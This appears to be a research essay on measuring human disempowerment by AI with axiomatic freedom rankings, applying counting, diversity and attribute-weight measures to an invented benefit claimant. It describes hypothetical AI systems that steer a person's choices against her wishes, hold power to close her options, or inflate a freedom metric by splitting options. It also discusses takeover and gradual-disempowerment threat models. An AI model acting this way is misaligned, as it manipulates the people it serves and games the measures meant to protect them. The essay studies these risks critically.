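# Measuring human disempowerment by AI with axiomatic rankings of opportunity sets

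## Power as a set of options, and what it would mean to lose it

A freedom ranking is a rule for deciding which of two sets of options gives a person more freedom. Economists and philosophers have studied such rankings since the 1980s as part of social choice theory, the field that uses formal methods to compare and combine preferences, votes and other judgements. They write down conditions, called axioms, that an acceptable ranking should meet, and then prove which rankings, if any, meet all of them. Several writers argue that people could lose power to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and anyone who makes that claim needs a way to compare the power people have now with the power they had before. If a person's power depends at least partly on the options open to them, freedom rankings are an obvious candidate for making that comparison.

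*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI system seizing it. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human workers, audiences and officials. As AI takes over more of the labour and thinking, both influences weaken. A state that no longer needs its citizens to staff its offices and courts, for example, has less reason to listen to them. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, a decline in human influence compared with that of AI systems, from absolute disempowerment, a decline in what people can bring about at all. It also argues that people will have to detect and quantify the loss to respond to it, but lack external reference points for doing so. For instance, it is not obvious how to tell AI that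 augments human influence from AI that displaces it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse and omits organised resistance. This objection casts doubt on the forecast but hardly removes the need for a measure.

*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) examines what "disempowerment" means, starting from an older distinction in political philosophy between power over somebody, which is the ability to get her to do what she would not otherwise do, and power to do things, which is the capacity for a broad range of actions. Bales says that a person suffers domination when another party holds illegitimate power over her, and incapacitation when she loses the power to build a flourishing life, which includes finding food and shelter and forming social ties. Humanity suffers disenfranchisement to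 the extent that it lacks influence over the shape of civilisation. The distinctions matter because one party's gain in power need not be another's loss. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and leaves other people able to do more, whereas one party can dominate only if another is dominated. Bales mostly leaves open whether disempowerment is bad, and remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's.

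A list of options fairly directly describes the power to do things, but it describes domination much less well because domination is a relation between two parties.

Disempowerment can then be defined as a fall in a person's or group's power relative to a stated baseline. The choice of baseline matters. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) subtracts what a person actually attains from what she could have attained without an AI advisor, judging both by the goals she began with. The comparison is always with her original, unassisted self, even though her unassisted competence may since have declined with disuse. Oberman lists this as a limitation.

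A measure of human power might also serve as an AI system's objective, as Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their metric treats power as the capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. A bad metric is more harmful in this role, because a capable system that maximises it will reshape people's circumstances to raise the number, whereas a statistician who uses it will publish a misleading figure.

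### The vocabulary of freedom rankings

An opportunity set is a set of mutually exclusive options, any one of which a person can get by choosing it. Someone who can get to work by train, bus or bicycle has the opportunity set {train, bus, bicycle}. A lift that depends on a neighbour's consent is not in the set. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of the field, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) warn that this definition omits information, such as why an option is missing. If a man cannot choose a career in football, it may matter a good deal whether the state has barred him because he is black or a physical disability rules it out, but an analysis that takes the set as given cannot distinguish these cases.

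A freedom ranking is a relation between opportunity sets, where S ≽ T means that S offers at least as much freedom as T. If T ≽ S also holds, the two sets offer the same amount of freedom (S ∼ T). If not, S offers strictly more (S ≻ T). Most people would accept {train, bus} ≽ {train}, because someone who has both options can still take the train.

A complete ranking orders every pair of sets, while a partial one leaves some pairs unranked. Set inclusion is a partial ranking: S ranks at least as high as T if and only if S contains everything in T. It places {train, bus} above {train} but does not rank {train} against {bus}. The cardinality ranking, under which a set offers more freedom if and only if it has more options, is complete for finite sets because their sizes can always be compared. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, finds neither satisfactory and writes of the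 "severe incompleteness" of inclusion and the "profound arbitrariness" of counting.

A partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of option sets unranked, can still be accurate. Oberman compares a person who is wealthy but housebound with one who is poor but mobile. Each has advantages that the other lacks, so ranking one above the other requires some further input, such as a utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is). In practice, though, if the only defensible ranking is partial, an AI system will sometimes clearly change a person's position without anyone being able to say whether she has lost power.

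Transitivity requires that if S ≽ T and T ≽ U, then S ≽ U. If {train, bus} offers at least as much freedom as {bicycle}, and {bicycle} at least as much as {train}, then {train, bus} must offer at least as much as {train}. This matters when a person's options change gradually, through a long series of small adjustments. If every new set offers at least as much freedom as the one before it, the last set offers at least as much as the first. So if the last set offers less freedom than the first, at least one step was either a loss or a change that the ranking leaves unranked. Foster's freedom rankings are all transitive, though he does not require them to be complete.

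An axiom is a condition that a ranking or measure must satisfy. For example, no-choice indifference is the axiom that all sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because with one option there is nothing to choose. It implies that {train} ∼ {bus}. Axioms of this kind are easy to state and to argue about one at a time, and the theorems show what they imply together.

A characterisation theorem is a proof that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a list of axioms. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved in 1990 that the cardinality ranking is the only transitive ranking that satisfies no-choice indifference and two further axioms. Anyone who finds counting options absurd as a measure of freedom therefore has to reject at least one of those conditions. An impossibility theorem is a proof that no rule satisfies every axiom on a list. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had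 already shown that no transitive ranking satisfies both no-choice indifference and two plausible principles about adding options to a set, provided there is at least one pair of options that all reasonable people would rank the same way.

### How much freedom, and what it is worth

Two people can disagree about a freedom ranking because they are ranking different things. Barberà and colleagues credit the philosopher Martin van Hees with separating the content of a conception of freedom from the value one attaches to that freedom. A town that opens a second bus line with the same stops and timetable as the first may have given its residents more freedom in the sense of more options, even if the new line is worth nothing to them. In *A Measure of Freedom*, Carter (1999) studies the extent of freedom, asking what it means to say that one society is freer than another or that everyone has a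 right to equal freedom, and whether overall freedom can be measured.

The main distinction is between freedom's instrumental and intrinsic value. Freedom has instrumental value if it is good for what it brings about and intrinsic value if it is good in itself. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* illustrates the difference with two people. One can buy insurance or go without, and she buys it. The other can only buy it. Both end up insured, so if the first is better off, and having the choice brought her no other benefit, the reason must be the choice itself.

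Barberà and colleagues set out five reasons why having options may be valuable, four instrumental and one intrinsic. Options may let a person satisfy the preferences she has now, and a wider set may insure her against not knowing what she will prefer later. The other two instrumental reasons, which go back to John Stuart Mill, are that free choice makes society more diverse in the long run and that choosing develops a person's faculties, at least when the choice is a real one, unlike the choice between a good apple and a rotten one. The intrinsic reason, for which they cite Robert Nozick, is that a person's life has meaning only if she shapes it by her own choices.

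These accounts have different implications for AI. Suppose a system reliably picks for its user whatever she would have liked best. On the first account, she has lost nothing. On Mill's, she has lost the exercise that choosing gave her faculties, and on Nozick's, she may have lost what matters most. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, divides the literature by whether an account measures the extent of freedom or its value, and by whether it treats that value as instrumental or intrinsic. The same division arises for humanity as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and adds that assessing such a loss requires normative judgements about which forms of influence matter. A measure of extent alone would avoid those judgements,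 but it is an open question whether it can also give sensible results.

### Five situations

An invented example allows every measure to be applied to the same case. Its circumstances and numbers are not drawn from any real agency or AI system. A public office has refused a woman's claim for a benefit. She can appeal, which puts her case before an official; sue, which puts it before a court; or settle, which pays her a fixed sum. In the baseline situation, each of these effects is certain. An AI system then changes her position in one of four ways.

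| Situation | What she faces |
|---|---|
| A, baseline | She can appeal to an official, go to court or take a settlement. Each action is certain to have its intended effect. |
| B, duplication | She can choose only among six settlement offers that differ by a few euros. The best of them equals the settlement in A. |
| C, unreliability | The three actions remain, but each brings its intended outcome with probability 1/2 and each of the other two outcomes with probability 1/4. |
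| D, steering | All three actions work as in A, but she follows the system's advice to settle 80% of the time, whatever she wants. |
| E, revocability | All three actions work as in A. The system could close the appeal and the court at any time and has not done so. |

Which of these changes should a good measure register as a loss?

Duplication looks like the easiest case. She has more options than before, but she can no longer turn to the official or the court, and all she has left is six settlement offers that differ only in size. It would be hard to defend a measure that counted this as a gain in power. But it may not be a loss in every case. If she would have settled anyway, the best offer gives her exactly what she would have had. Someone could then object on her behalf only if they value options she doesn't take or think she might have changed her mind.

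With unreliability, she has the same three actions as in A, and every outcome that was possible in A is still possible, but choosing an outcome no longer guarantees it. She may file an appeal and find that the system has processed it as a settlement. The definition of an opportunity set no longer strictly fits her position, because she now chooses among lotteries instead of outcomes. Few people would deny that she has less power than in A, so this case mainly tests whether a measure can represent the loss at all.

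Steering is a harder case because every route is open and works. The woman mostly settles "whatever she wants", even when she wants a hearing in court. That condition answers the objection that she is free to ignore the advice, and that people do not lose power by following a good lawyer's recommendation. Oberman argues that "free to ignore it" describes a single exchange, whereas reliance on an advisor builds up over many. Foster would place part of the problem outside the opportunity set. Following Amartya Sen, he separates the opportunity aspect of freedom, the range of options a person has, from the process aspect, how the choice comes about. In his example, a graduate named Jill becomes a teacher. If a village chieftain pressed her into it, or an official chose for her, something has gone wrong even if she would have picked teaching herself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of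 real conversations with AI assistants, goes further in this direction and defines the disempowerment it looks for by outcomes, not capacities. By such a definition, a woman who settles against her own wishes has lost something, however many alternatives she had.

Comparing outcomes cannot detect revocability, because so far nothing has happened to her. If the system never closes the appeal or the court, her case will run exactly as it would have run in A. Yet she now has two of her three options only for as long as the system leaves them open, and Bales's definition of domination covers an ability to control that nobody has exercised. Oberman, too, counts as a person's power only what she can secure whatever the other party does. But it is hard to say which unexercised abilities should count. A parliament could have abolished the appeal before any AI system arrived, and if every unexercised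 ability to remove an option reduces a person's power, she has much less power in A than it seems. Someone who wants E to count as a loss and A to remain a fair baseline must be able to say how the system's hold over her differs from the parliament's. In Bales's account, the answer has to come from what makes a hold "illegitimate". He largely leaves that open, though he suggests that it matters whether the holder can act against a person's interests or without regard to them.

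## Counting the options: the cardinality ranking

The simplest way to compare the claimant's position before and after each change is to count her options. Hardly anyone thinks a count captures everything important about freedom, but the theorem that Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* is an unusually strong argument for counting.

### The axioms and the proof

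The first of the theorem's three axioms, no-choice indifference, requires that {x} ∼ {y} for any options x and y. Barberà and colleagues credit it to Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, who introduced it in 1982 as the "principle of no choice". Pattanaik and Xu proposed the same condition eight years later without knowing of that work.

Simple expansion monotonicity requires that {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options x and y. Someone who could only take the train has more freedom once they can also take the bus.

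Under strong independence, adding the same new option to two sets leaves their ranking unchanged, and so does removing an option they share. Formally, if x belongs to neither S nor T, then S ≽ T if and only if S ∪ {x} ≽ T ∪ {x}, where S ∪ {x} is the set S with x added.

The theorem states that a transitive relation satisfies these axioms if and only if it is the cardinality ranking, under which S ≽ T exactly when |S| ≥ |T|. Here |S| is the number of options in S. None of the axioms mentions counting, and none requires the ranking to be complete.

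Barberà and colleagues give the full proof, which is short enough to illustrate with four ways of getting to work: train, bus, bicycle and car. By no-choice indifference, all sets with one option tie, so {train} ties with {bicycle}. By strong independence, they still tie when the bus is added to both, so {train, bus} ties with {bicycle, bus}. The same reasoning applies to any two pairs with an option in common. The pairs {train, bus} and {bicycle, car} have no option in common, but each shares one with {bicycle, bus}. Both therefore tie with {bicycle, bus} and, by transitivity, with each other. So all sets of two options offer the same freedom.

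The same argument shows that any two sets of three options tie. If they share an option, removing it leaves two pairs, which tie, so the original sets tie too. If they share nothing, replacing one option in the first set with one from the second gives a set that overlaps with both, and so ties with both. In general, if all sets of n options tie, all sets of n + 1 options must tie too, so any two sets of the same size tie.

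It remains to show that larger sets rank above smaller ones. Simple expansion monotonicity gives {train, bus} ≻ {train}. Adding the bicycle to both sides gives {train, bus, bicycle} ≻ {train, bicycle}. Since all pairs tie with one another, and so do all sets of three, any set of three ranks above any pair. Repeating this step extends the result to larger sets and to sets whose sizes differ by more than one.

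Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle". According to *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote 2021), they later rejected some of their own conditions because the result seemed absurd to them.

### Which axiom does the work

Foster weakens the axioms and asks which rankings still satisfy them. If adding a second option can leave freedom unchanged but never reduce it, the only new ranking allowed is the trivial one, on which all sets offer the same freedom. So strict monotonicity does little except rule out that ranking.

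Strong independence is easier to doubt. Suppose {train, bus} offers more freedom than {bicycle}, and then both commuters get free use of a taxi at any hour. They are now arguably equally free, because the taxi makes everything else irrelevant, but strong independence rules this out. Foster keeps only a weaker half of the axiom, under which adding the same option to both sets can produce a tie but cannot reverse the ranking. The rankings that satisfy the weakened set of axioms count options up to a cap, so with a cap of three, for instance, a fourth option adds nothing.

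All of these rankings still take no account of what the options are. Foster concludes that no-choice indifference is the key axiom because it makes single options interchangeable, and even the weakened form of independence extends this to sets of every size. He also rewrites the count as a sum in which each available option contributes 1. Without no-choice indifference, he suggests, options might carry different weights, so that access to a court could contribute 5 and a settlement 1. But having to choose these weights would remove much of the appeal of counting.

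### Ratios and volumes

Steiner (1983) proposed a measure of freedom in *How Free*, seven years before the theorem. He begins with comparisons that people make readily until they think about the grounds for them, such as whether a poor farmer in the Appalachians has more liberty than the inmate of a comfortable modern prison. His measure is the ratio F / (F + U), where F is the number of listed actions that a person is free to take and U is the number that others prevent her from taking. Someone who is free to take 30 of 40 listed actions scores 0.75.

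The ratio's denominator also counts the options that others prevent, which the cardinality ranking ignores. Suppose two people have one option each, and others prevent the first from doing one more thing and the second from doing nine. By no-choice indifference they are equally free, but their ratios are 1/2 and 1/10.

Steiner justifies the ratio by saying that a person is freer the more she can do and less free the more others prevent her from doing. Cote points out that many other formulas fit this description, including F − U, F / (1 + U) and Matthew Kramer's F² / (F + U). These formulas can give opposite rankings. For example, one person might be free to do 3 things and prevented from doing none, while another is free to do 30 and prevented from doing 10. The first person is freer by Steiner's ratio (1 against 0.75) and by F / (1 + U) (3 against about 2.7), but the second is much freer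 by F − U (20 against 3) and by Kramer's formula (22.5 against 3). Anyone who counts both freedoms and restrictions has to decide how to weigh them against each other, and Steiner's two principles are not enough to decide this.

Counting also fails when there are infinitely many options. If a shopper can buy any fraction of a unit of bread or cheese, she has infinitely many possible purchases whether she can spend up to 100 euros or up to 200. *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2000) proposes axioms for such cases. Barberà and colleagues report that one ranking that satisfies these axioms compares volumes, or areas when there are only two goods. If bread and cheese each cost one euro a unit, the possible purchases form a triangle with an area of 5,000 for the 100-euro budget and 20,000 for the 200-euro budget.

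That puts the richer shopper ahead, as one would expect. But if the shop runs out of cheese, the first shopper's possible purchases form a line, which has no area. By this measure she is then no freer than someone with no choice at all, even though she can still buy any amount of bread up to 100 units.

### Walking home or hopping home

Amartya Sen criticized no-choice indifference with an example about going home from the office. In one case he is allowed only to walk normally, and in the other only to hop on one leg. Each case offers a single option, so no-choice indifference implies that he is equally free in both. Sen finds this absurd, because he wants to walk. The same reasoning counts against simple expansion monotonicity, because permission to hop seems to add nothing if he can already walk home.

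One reply distinguishes how much freedom a person has from what that freedom is worth. Sen has no choice in either case, so the extent of his freedom is the same, though being allowed to walk is worth more to him. Cote gives this reply, holding that the quality of a person's options affects only the value of her freedom. He is more certain that two people without any choice are equally unfree than of any theory that denies it. Sen's own phrase, "effective freedom", suggests that the two sides are partly measuring different things.

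Carter defends measuring freedom without regard to the value of the options. Interviewed by Costella (2021) in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, he says that liberals generally treat freedom as an independent standard and do not define it in terms of utility or wellbeing. If an option added to a person's freedom only when it was valuable in itself, he argues, there would already be reason enough to provide it, and talk of her overall freedom would add nothing. He thinks that people do care about freedom as such. A newly released prisoner is glad to be able to do things in general, even with nothing particular in mind. Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, disagrees, and holds that the value of the actions a person is free to do fully explains why freedom matters. On his view, a pure measure of extent would measure something with no importance of its own.

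Foster thinks the axiom's plausibility depends on the available information. If nobody knows anything about the quality of the options, treating them all alike may be the best one can do, but if the person's preferences are known, supporters of the axiom have to explain why they ignore those preferences.

The distinction between extent and value makes the axiom defensible, but it also limits what we can conclude from a count. Suppose two claimants start with the same three options, and an AI system leaves one with only a fair hearing and the other with only a poor settlement. Each has lost two options, so by the count their losses are equal. Any judgement that the second claimant is worse off has to rest on something other than the count.

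### What counts as one option

Even to measure pure extent, one has to decide what counts as a separate option. In the baseline, the claimant has three options if appealing and suing count separately, but only two if both count as contesting the decision. She has four if suing with a lawyer also counts separately from suing without one, though her position is the same in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised June 2026) still lists the individuation and counting of actions among the problems of measuring overall freedom.

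Options are hard to count partly because philosophers disagree about what an action is. Consider a driver who extends her arm, puts it out of the window and signals a turn. On Alvin Goldman's theory, she performs three acts, because each has a different property. But a single movement may have indefinitely many such properties, and if so, there is no definite number to put into Steiner's ratio. On Donald Davidson's theory, she performs one act, the movement of her arm, which can be described in three ways.

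Carter sides with Davidson and counts bodily movements. To keep their number finite, he divides space and time into a grid of small cells and tells movements apart by the cells they occupy. This leaves out the effects of a movement. If two people can clap but only one would start an avalanche by doing so, that person can surely do more. Carter therefore gives each movement a weight proportional to the space and time that it and its foreseeable consequences take up. If two movements would have the same consequences, as when someone could fire the same shot with either hand, he counts those consequences only once.

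This makes the count definite, but it also makes freedom depend on physical size. Cote objects that a person sitting at a computer can watch a film, mark essays or play chess, and these very different activities take up nearly the same region of space and time because the person makes much the same movements in the same place. The same is true of a claimant who can appeal, sue or settle through one website. Carter could answer that the later consequences differ, since a lawsuit may bring people together in a courtroom. But it would be odd if the claimant's freedom to sue counted for more because the courtroom was large.

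Carter does not expect anyone to carry out the physical measurements. He proposes the market value of a person's resources and skills as a rough substitute. By that standard, a worker loses freedom when automation destroys the market value of her skills, even if nobody forbids her anything. This fits the worry about gradual disempowerment fairly well. However, Cote doubts that we can learn about any specific freedom, such as freedom of speech, from a person's total wealth.

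Cote thinks theories of action are the wrong place to look for a definition of an option. The axioms leave open what an option is, so whoever makes the comparison can choose descriptions that suit the purpose. Someone studying freedom of speech might list types of speech, such as religious or anti-government speech, instead of every possible sentence. This advice is sensible for a researcher with no stake in the result, but less reassuring if the count serves as an AI system's objective. Dividing any option into two always raises the score, so a system that can influence the list could raise its score without giving anybody a new power.

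### The five situations by number

With the options as first described, the cardinality ranking gives the claimant a score of 3 in the baseline and 6 under duplication. The table also shows the capped count and two versions of the ratio.

| Situation | Count | Count capped at three | Ratio, all eight actions listed | Ratio, offers nobody made left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, baseline | 3 | 3 | 3/8 | 3/3 |
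| B, duplication | 6 | 3 | 6/8 | 6/8 |
| C, unreliability | 3 | 3 | 3/8 | 3/3 |
| D, steering | 3 | 3 | 3/8 | 3/3 |
| E, revocability | 3 | 3 | 3/8 | 3/3 |

Duplicating options counts as a gain under the plain count. The capped count doesn't change, but it also wouldn't change if she had gained three valuable new remedies. An obvious fix is to give less credit for options that resemble one another, which requires a way to measure resemblance.

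Whether Steiner's ratio registers duplication as a loss depends on what counts as prevention. A and B together contain eight actions: appealing, suing and accepting any of six settlements. If she counts as unfree to accept the five offers missing from A, duplication doubles her score from 3/8 to 6/8. If nobody prevents her from accepting an offer that nobody has made, she starts with a perfect score, which falls to 6/8 when the appeal and the court close.

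The counts only rank the situations. A score of 6 does not mean twice as much freedom as a score of 3, because the squares or logarithms of the counts would give the same order. Cote makes a similar point against Carter by analogy, noting that someone who earns twice as much as her neighbour need not be twice as well off. The logarithms reappear in reinforcement learning as the simplest case of channel-capacity empowerment.

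The other three changes leave the count at 3. For unreliability, this holds only if one counts the actions she can start. If one counts only the outcomes she can be sure of getting, the set is empty, and the ranking does not cover empty sets. Foster mentions Walter Bossert's objection to the source of this problem, Pattanaik and Xu's assumption that people completely control which option they get. Foster also considers letting an option belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. If the degree were the probability of success, her score would fall from 3 to 1.5, which would at least reflect the loss. He conjectures that suitable axioms lead to a rule of this general kind.

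Steering doesn't change the count, because the count includes every option available to her before she chooses. Her tendency to choose against her own wishes only affects which option she picks.

When options can be revoked, the score depends on which obstacles count. Steiner and Carter consider a person free to do something if nobody actually stops her, which leaves her with three options. Cote notes that other philosophers also require that nobody could easily stop her. On their view, only the settlement belongs in her opportunity set, and the score falls to 1. The three axioms fit either view because they apply only after someone has decided what each set contains.

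## Counting only options that differ: diversity

Counting options implies that a commuter who can take a red car or a blue car is as free as one who can take a red car or the train, though the second plainly has more choice about how to travel. Pattanaik and Xu raised this objection to their own theorem. By no-choice indifference, {blue car} ties with {train}. Strong independence preserves this tie when a red car is added to both sets, so {blue car, red car} ties with {train, red car}. The axiom therefore prevents a ranking from reflecting that the red car is almost a copy of the blue car but quite unlike the train.

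The claimant's six settlement offers raise her count in the same way. Pattanaik and Xu suggested giving up strong independence, but deciding what should replace it is harder.

### The range of a set

*Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) describes each option by a list of numbers, such as a journey's cost and duration, so that every option becomes a point in space. The range of a set is its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all its points. For three points this is usually a triangle. A set S offers at least as much freedom as a set T if the hull of T fits inside the hull of S, possibly after shifting T or reflecting it along one of the dimensions. The rule excludes rotations because one dimension may matter more than another.

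This rule is the only transitive ranking of the pairs it can compare that meets three conditions: (1) shifting a set leaves its freedom unchanged, (2) so does reflecting it, and (3) a new option adds freedom if and only if it lies outside the hull of the existing options. These conditions imply simple expansion monotonicity. They also imply no-choice indifference, because any single point can be shifted onto any other. The rule drops only strong independence. But it needs numerical coordinates for every option, and Klemisch-Ahlert concedes that these are hard to find for things like self-respect.

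The rule also leaves many pairs unranked, including the claimant's situations A and B on one natural description of them. Suppose we describe each of her options by three numbers: the money it pays, whether an official hears her (1 or 0) and whether a court does (1 or 0). The six offers in B form a short line parallel to the money axis. Her three options in A form a tilted triangle that contains no line parallel to that axis, so neither hull fits inside the other. If we describe the options by money alone, A ranks above B as long as the payments in A span a wider range than those in B.

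Options inside the hull do not count. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this even for free speech, which on this view depends mainly on how extreme the permitted opinions are, so permitting moderate ones as well adds no freedom. van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, finds this odd, because a country that permits every opinion except those of the extreme right would then offer less freedom of speech than one that permits only the two extremes. One of Klemisch-Ahlert's arguments for using hulls is that a person who chooses many times can reach any average of her options. That may be reasonable for someone who commutes every day, but the claimant has only one case and must either appeal it or not.

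Klemisch-Ahlert also combines range with counting. If the count comes first and range only breaks ties, B again ranks above A, with six options to A's three. If range comes first, or if both criteria must agree, A and B remain unranked under the three-number description.

### Similarity classes

Pattanaik and Xu's own repair, in *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000), needs far less information. It requires only a judgment of whether each pair of options is similar. One then divides each set into the fewest possible classes whose options are all similar to each other. S offers at least as much freedom as T if and only if S needs at least as many classes as T. The set {train, red car} needs two classes, and {blue car, red car} needs one.

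Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, set out the axioms that single out this rule. They keep no-choice indifference but drop simple expansion monotonicity, because having a blue car as well as a red one adds no freedom. They replace it with a condition on sets whose members are all similar to one another. Adding an option to such a set increases freedom if the option is dissimilar to at least one member, and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged. They also replace strong independence with a condition on merging sets. If S ranks at least as high as T, and a group of similar options C ranks at least as high as another such group D, then S with C added must rank at least as high as T with D added, provided that C has no option in common with S, D has none in common with T, and adding C increases the number of classes in S. A matching condition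 covers strict rankings.

The phrase "as few classes as possible" is necessary because two options can both be similar to a third without being similar to each other. If payments within five euros of each other are similar, then 1,000 euros is similar to 1,004 and 1,004 to 1,008, but 1,000 is not similar to 1,008. The middle payment can share a class with either of the others, but the three payments need two classes either way.

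Unlike the plain count, this rule registers the claimant's loss of options in B. Her score falls from 3 in A to 1 in B if the six settlement offers are all similar to one another, while an appeal, a lawsuit and a settlement are all dissimilar. Her score is still 3 in the cases of unreliability, steering and revocability, because the list contains the same three dissimilar options.

The rule treats two options as either similar or not, so it ignores how different they are. Van Hees points out that a set containing a blue train and a red bus gets the same score as one containing a blue train and a glass of red wine. If no two options are similar, the rule is the same as the cardinality ranking.

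### Ranking the differences

Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, require somewhat more: a ranking of all pairs from most to least dissimilar, without numbers. They doubt that biologists could agree that a chimpanzee differs from a bee exactly twice as much as a trout differs from a salmon, but agreement that it differs more seems quite likely. Under their rule, set S is at least as diverse as set T if and only if S's most dissimilar pair is at least as dissimilar as T's.

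Their first axiom requires that sets of two options follow the ranking of pairs, and their second that adding options never reduces diversity. The third concerns three groups of options, B, C and D. If a set S is at least as diverse as any two of these groups combined, it must be at least as diverse as all three combined. The maximum rule is the only transitive ranking that satisfies these axioms. It also satisfies no-choice indifference and simple expansion monotonicity, but it violates strong independence.

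The rule also has a severe defect, which its inventors describe as a "veto power" of the most dissimilar pair. If walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel, the rule treats {foot, train} as exactly as diverse as {foot, train, car, bicycle}. It does rank the claimant's A above B, as long as some pair of her remedies differs more than any two offers do. But if going to court and settling are her most dissimilar options, an AI system could abolish the appeal without lowering the measured diversity. Bervoets and Gravel mention a refinement that breaks ties by looking at the next most dissimilar pair, and so on. This would reflect the loss of the appeal, but it would still rank a set below {foot, train} if the set's most dissimilar pair differed slightly less, however many other options it contained.

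### Van Hees's difficulties

Weighing the number of options against the size of their differences seems to require numerical distances. Van Hees assumes that every pair of options has one and tries to adjust strong independence to these distances. His restricted independence applies when the same option is added to two sets. If the sets were tied, the one farther from the new option must now rank higher, and if the distances are equal, the tie must remain. If one set already ranked higher, it must still do so as long as it is at least as far from the new option as the other set is. The example of the train and the cars seemed to call for such a condition.

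To apply the condition, one has to define the distance between an option and a whole set. The usual definition takes the distance to the nearest member. Van Hees proves that restricted independence then contradicts no-choice indifference as soon as there are four evenly spaced options, such as holidays in Greece of one, two, three and four weeks:

- By no-choice indifference, {1} ∼ {4}. Add the three-week holiday to both. It is two weeks away from 1 and one week away from 4, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}.
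- Add the two-week holiday to both. It is one week from the nearest member of each set, so the order stays the same and {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
- Start again from {1} ∼ {4}, but add the two-week holiday before the three-week one. The same reasoning gives {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2} and then {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

The proof does not assume that the ranking is transitive or complete. Measuring distance to the furthest member leads to a similar contradiction. A weighted mixture of the nearest and furthest distances does too, given five evenly spaced options and a stronger version of restricted independence that also covers adding a different option to each set.

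These definitions all disregard some of the distances. Adding up the distances from the new option to every member of the set removes the contradiction, and ranking sets by the total distance between all their pairs satisfies every condition so far. But this ranking can again favour adding a near-copy over adding a clearly different option. If two options lie at 0 and 10 on some scale, a new option at 5 adds 5 + 5 = 10 to the total. One at −0.1, almost identical to the option at 0, adds 0.1 + 10.1 = 10.2 and so appears to give more freedom.

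Van Hees therefore adds a condition called insensitivity to small differences, which says that a near-copy of an existing option must never add more freedom than an option far from all the existing ones. This condition, combined with the principle that the more distant of two possible additions to a set always gives more freedom, rules out the sum of distances, their average, and a mixture of the sum and the nearest distance. So each way of measuring distance that he tries either makes the conditions contradict one another or lets near-copies count too much.

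He takes for granted that diversity belongs in a freedom ranking. Carter denies this, and anyone who agrees with Carter can avoid the problem by continuing to rank sets by their number of options. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) disagrees with Carter. It holds that diversity indicates freedom better than quantity does, and proposes measuring diversity together with the value of the options.

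Van Hees points to two ways to include diversity. One is to use a weaker independence condition than his own, as Bossert and colleagues do. Theirs applies only when the option added to each set is the closest to the rest, and the two additions are equally far from the sets they join. Their measure repeatedly removes the option closest to the rest, notes its distance from the nearest one left, and adds up these distances. The set of holidays {1, 3} then scores 2 and {3, 4} scores 1, without contradiction. However, adding the four-week holiday to {3} raises the score from 0 to 1, while adding it to {1, 3} raises the score from 2 to 4. This is odd, because one would expect a new option to matter less to someone who already has more options.

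### Weighing attributes

The other way out avoids distances. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, define the diversity of a set as the total value of the attributes that at least one of its members has. If A stands for an attribute, identified with the set of options that have it, and λ_A ≥ 0 is its weight, then

v(S) = the sum of λ_A over all attributes A that some option in S has.

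Each attribute counts once, however many options share it. Suppose "being a car" has weight 4, each colour has weight 1 and "being a train" has weight 5. The red car, the blue car and the train are then worth 5 each on their own. The two cars together are worth 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the train and the red car together are worth 10. A near-copy therefore adds a little value, rather than its full value or none, and an option never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it.

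Strong independence can fail when some options share an attribute that others lack. It fails in this example because the blue car alone ties with the train alone, but adding the red car to each set puts the set with the train ahead. Whether the other two axioms of the cardinality theorem hold depends on the weights. No-choice indifference holds only if every option has the same total weight, as in this example. Simple expansion monotonicity holds only if, for any two options, each has a weighted attribute that the other lacks.

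This approach can require many weights. Nehring and Puppe explain in *Diversity* that n options have 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes, one for each non-empty group of options that might have something in common, so the eight options in A and B together have 255. There are far fewer pairwise differences, at most 56 even if the difference from x to y need not equal that from y to x. Pairwise differences are enough when attributes are nested, as biological categories are, or when they are intervals on a line. They are generally not enough when each pair among three options shares something the third lacks. The claimant's remedies may well be like this: an appeal and a lawsuit both give her a hearing, an appeal and a settlement both spare her a lawyer, and a lawsuit and a settlement both end the matter for good. *Query Answering under Volume-Based Diversity Functions* (2025) develops a more general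 model that avoids listing every group, though someone must still decide what matters.

Depending on the weights, replacing different options with near-duplicates can count as a loss or a gain. Suppose the appeal, the lawsuit and each settlement are worth 5 points on their own. Of a settlement's 5 points, t are for its exact amount and 5 − t are for what all settlements share. Situation A is worth 15. In situation B, the shared part counts once and the six exact amounts count separately, so the total is (5 − t) + 6t, or 5 + 5t. If t is 1, B is worth 10 and she has lost a third of her score. If t is 3, B is worth 20 and she appears to have gained.

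### Who draws the classes

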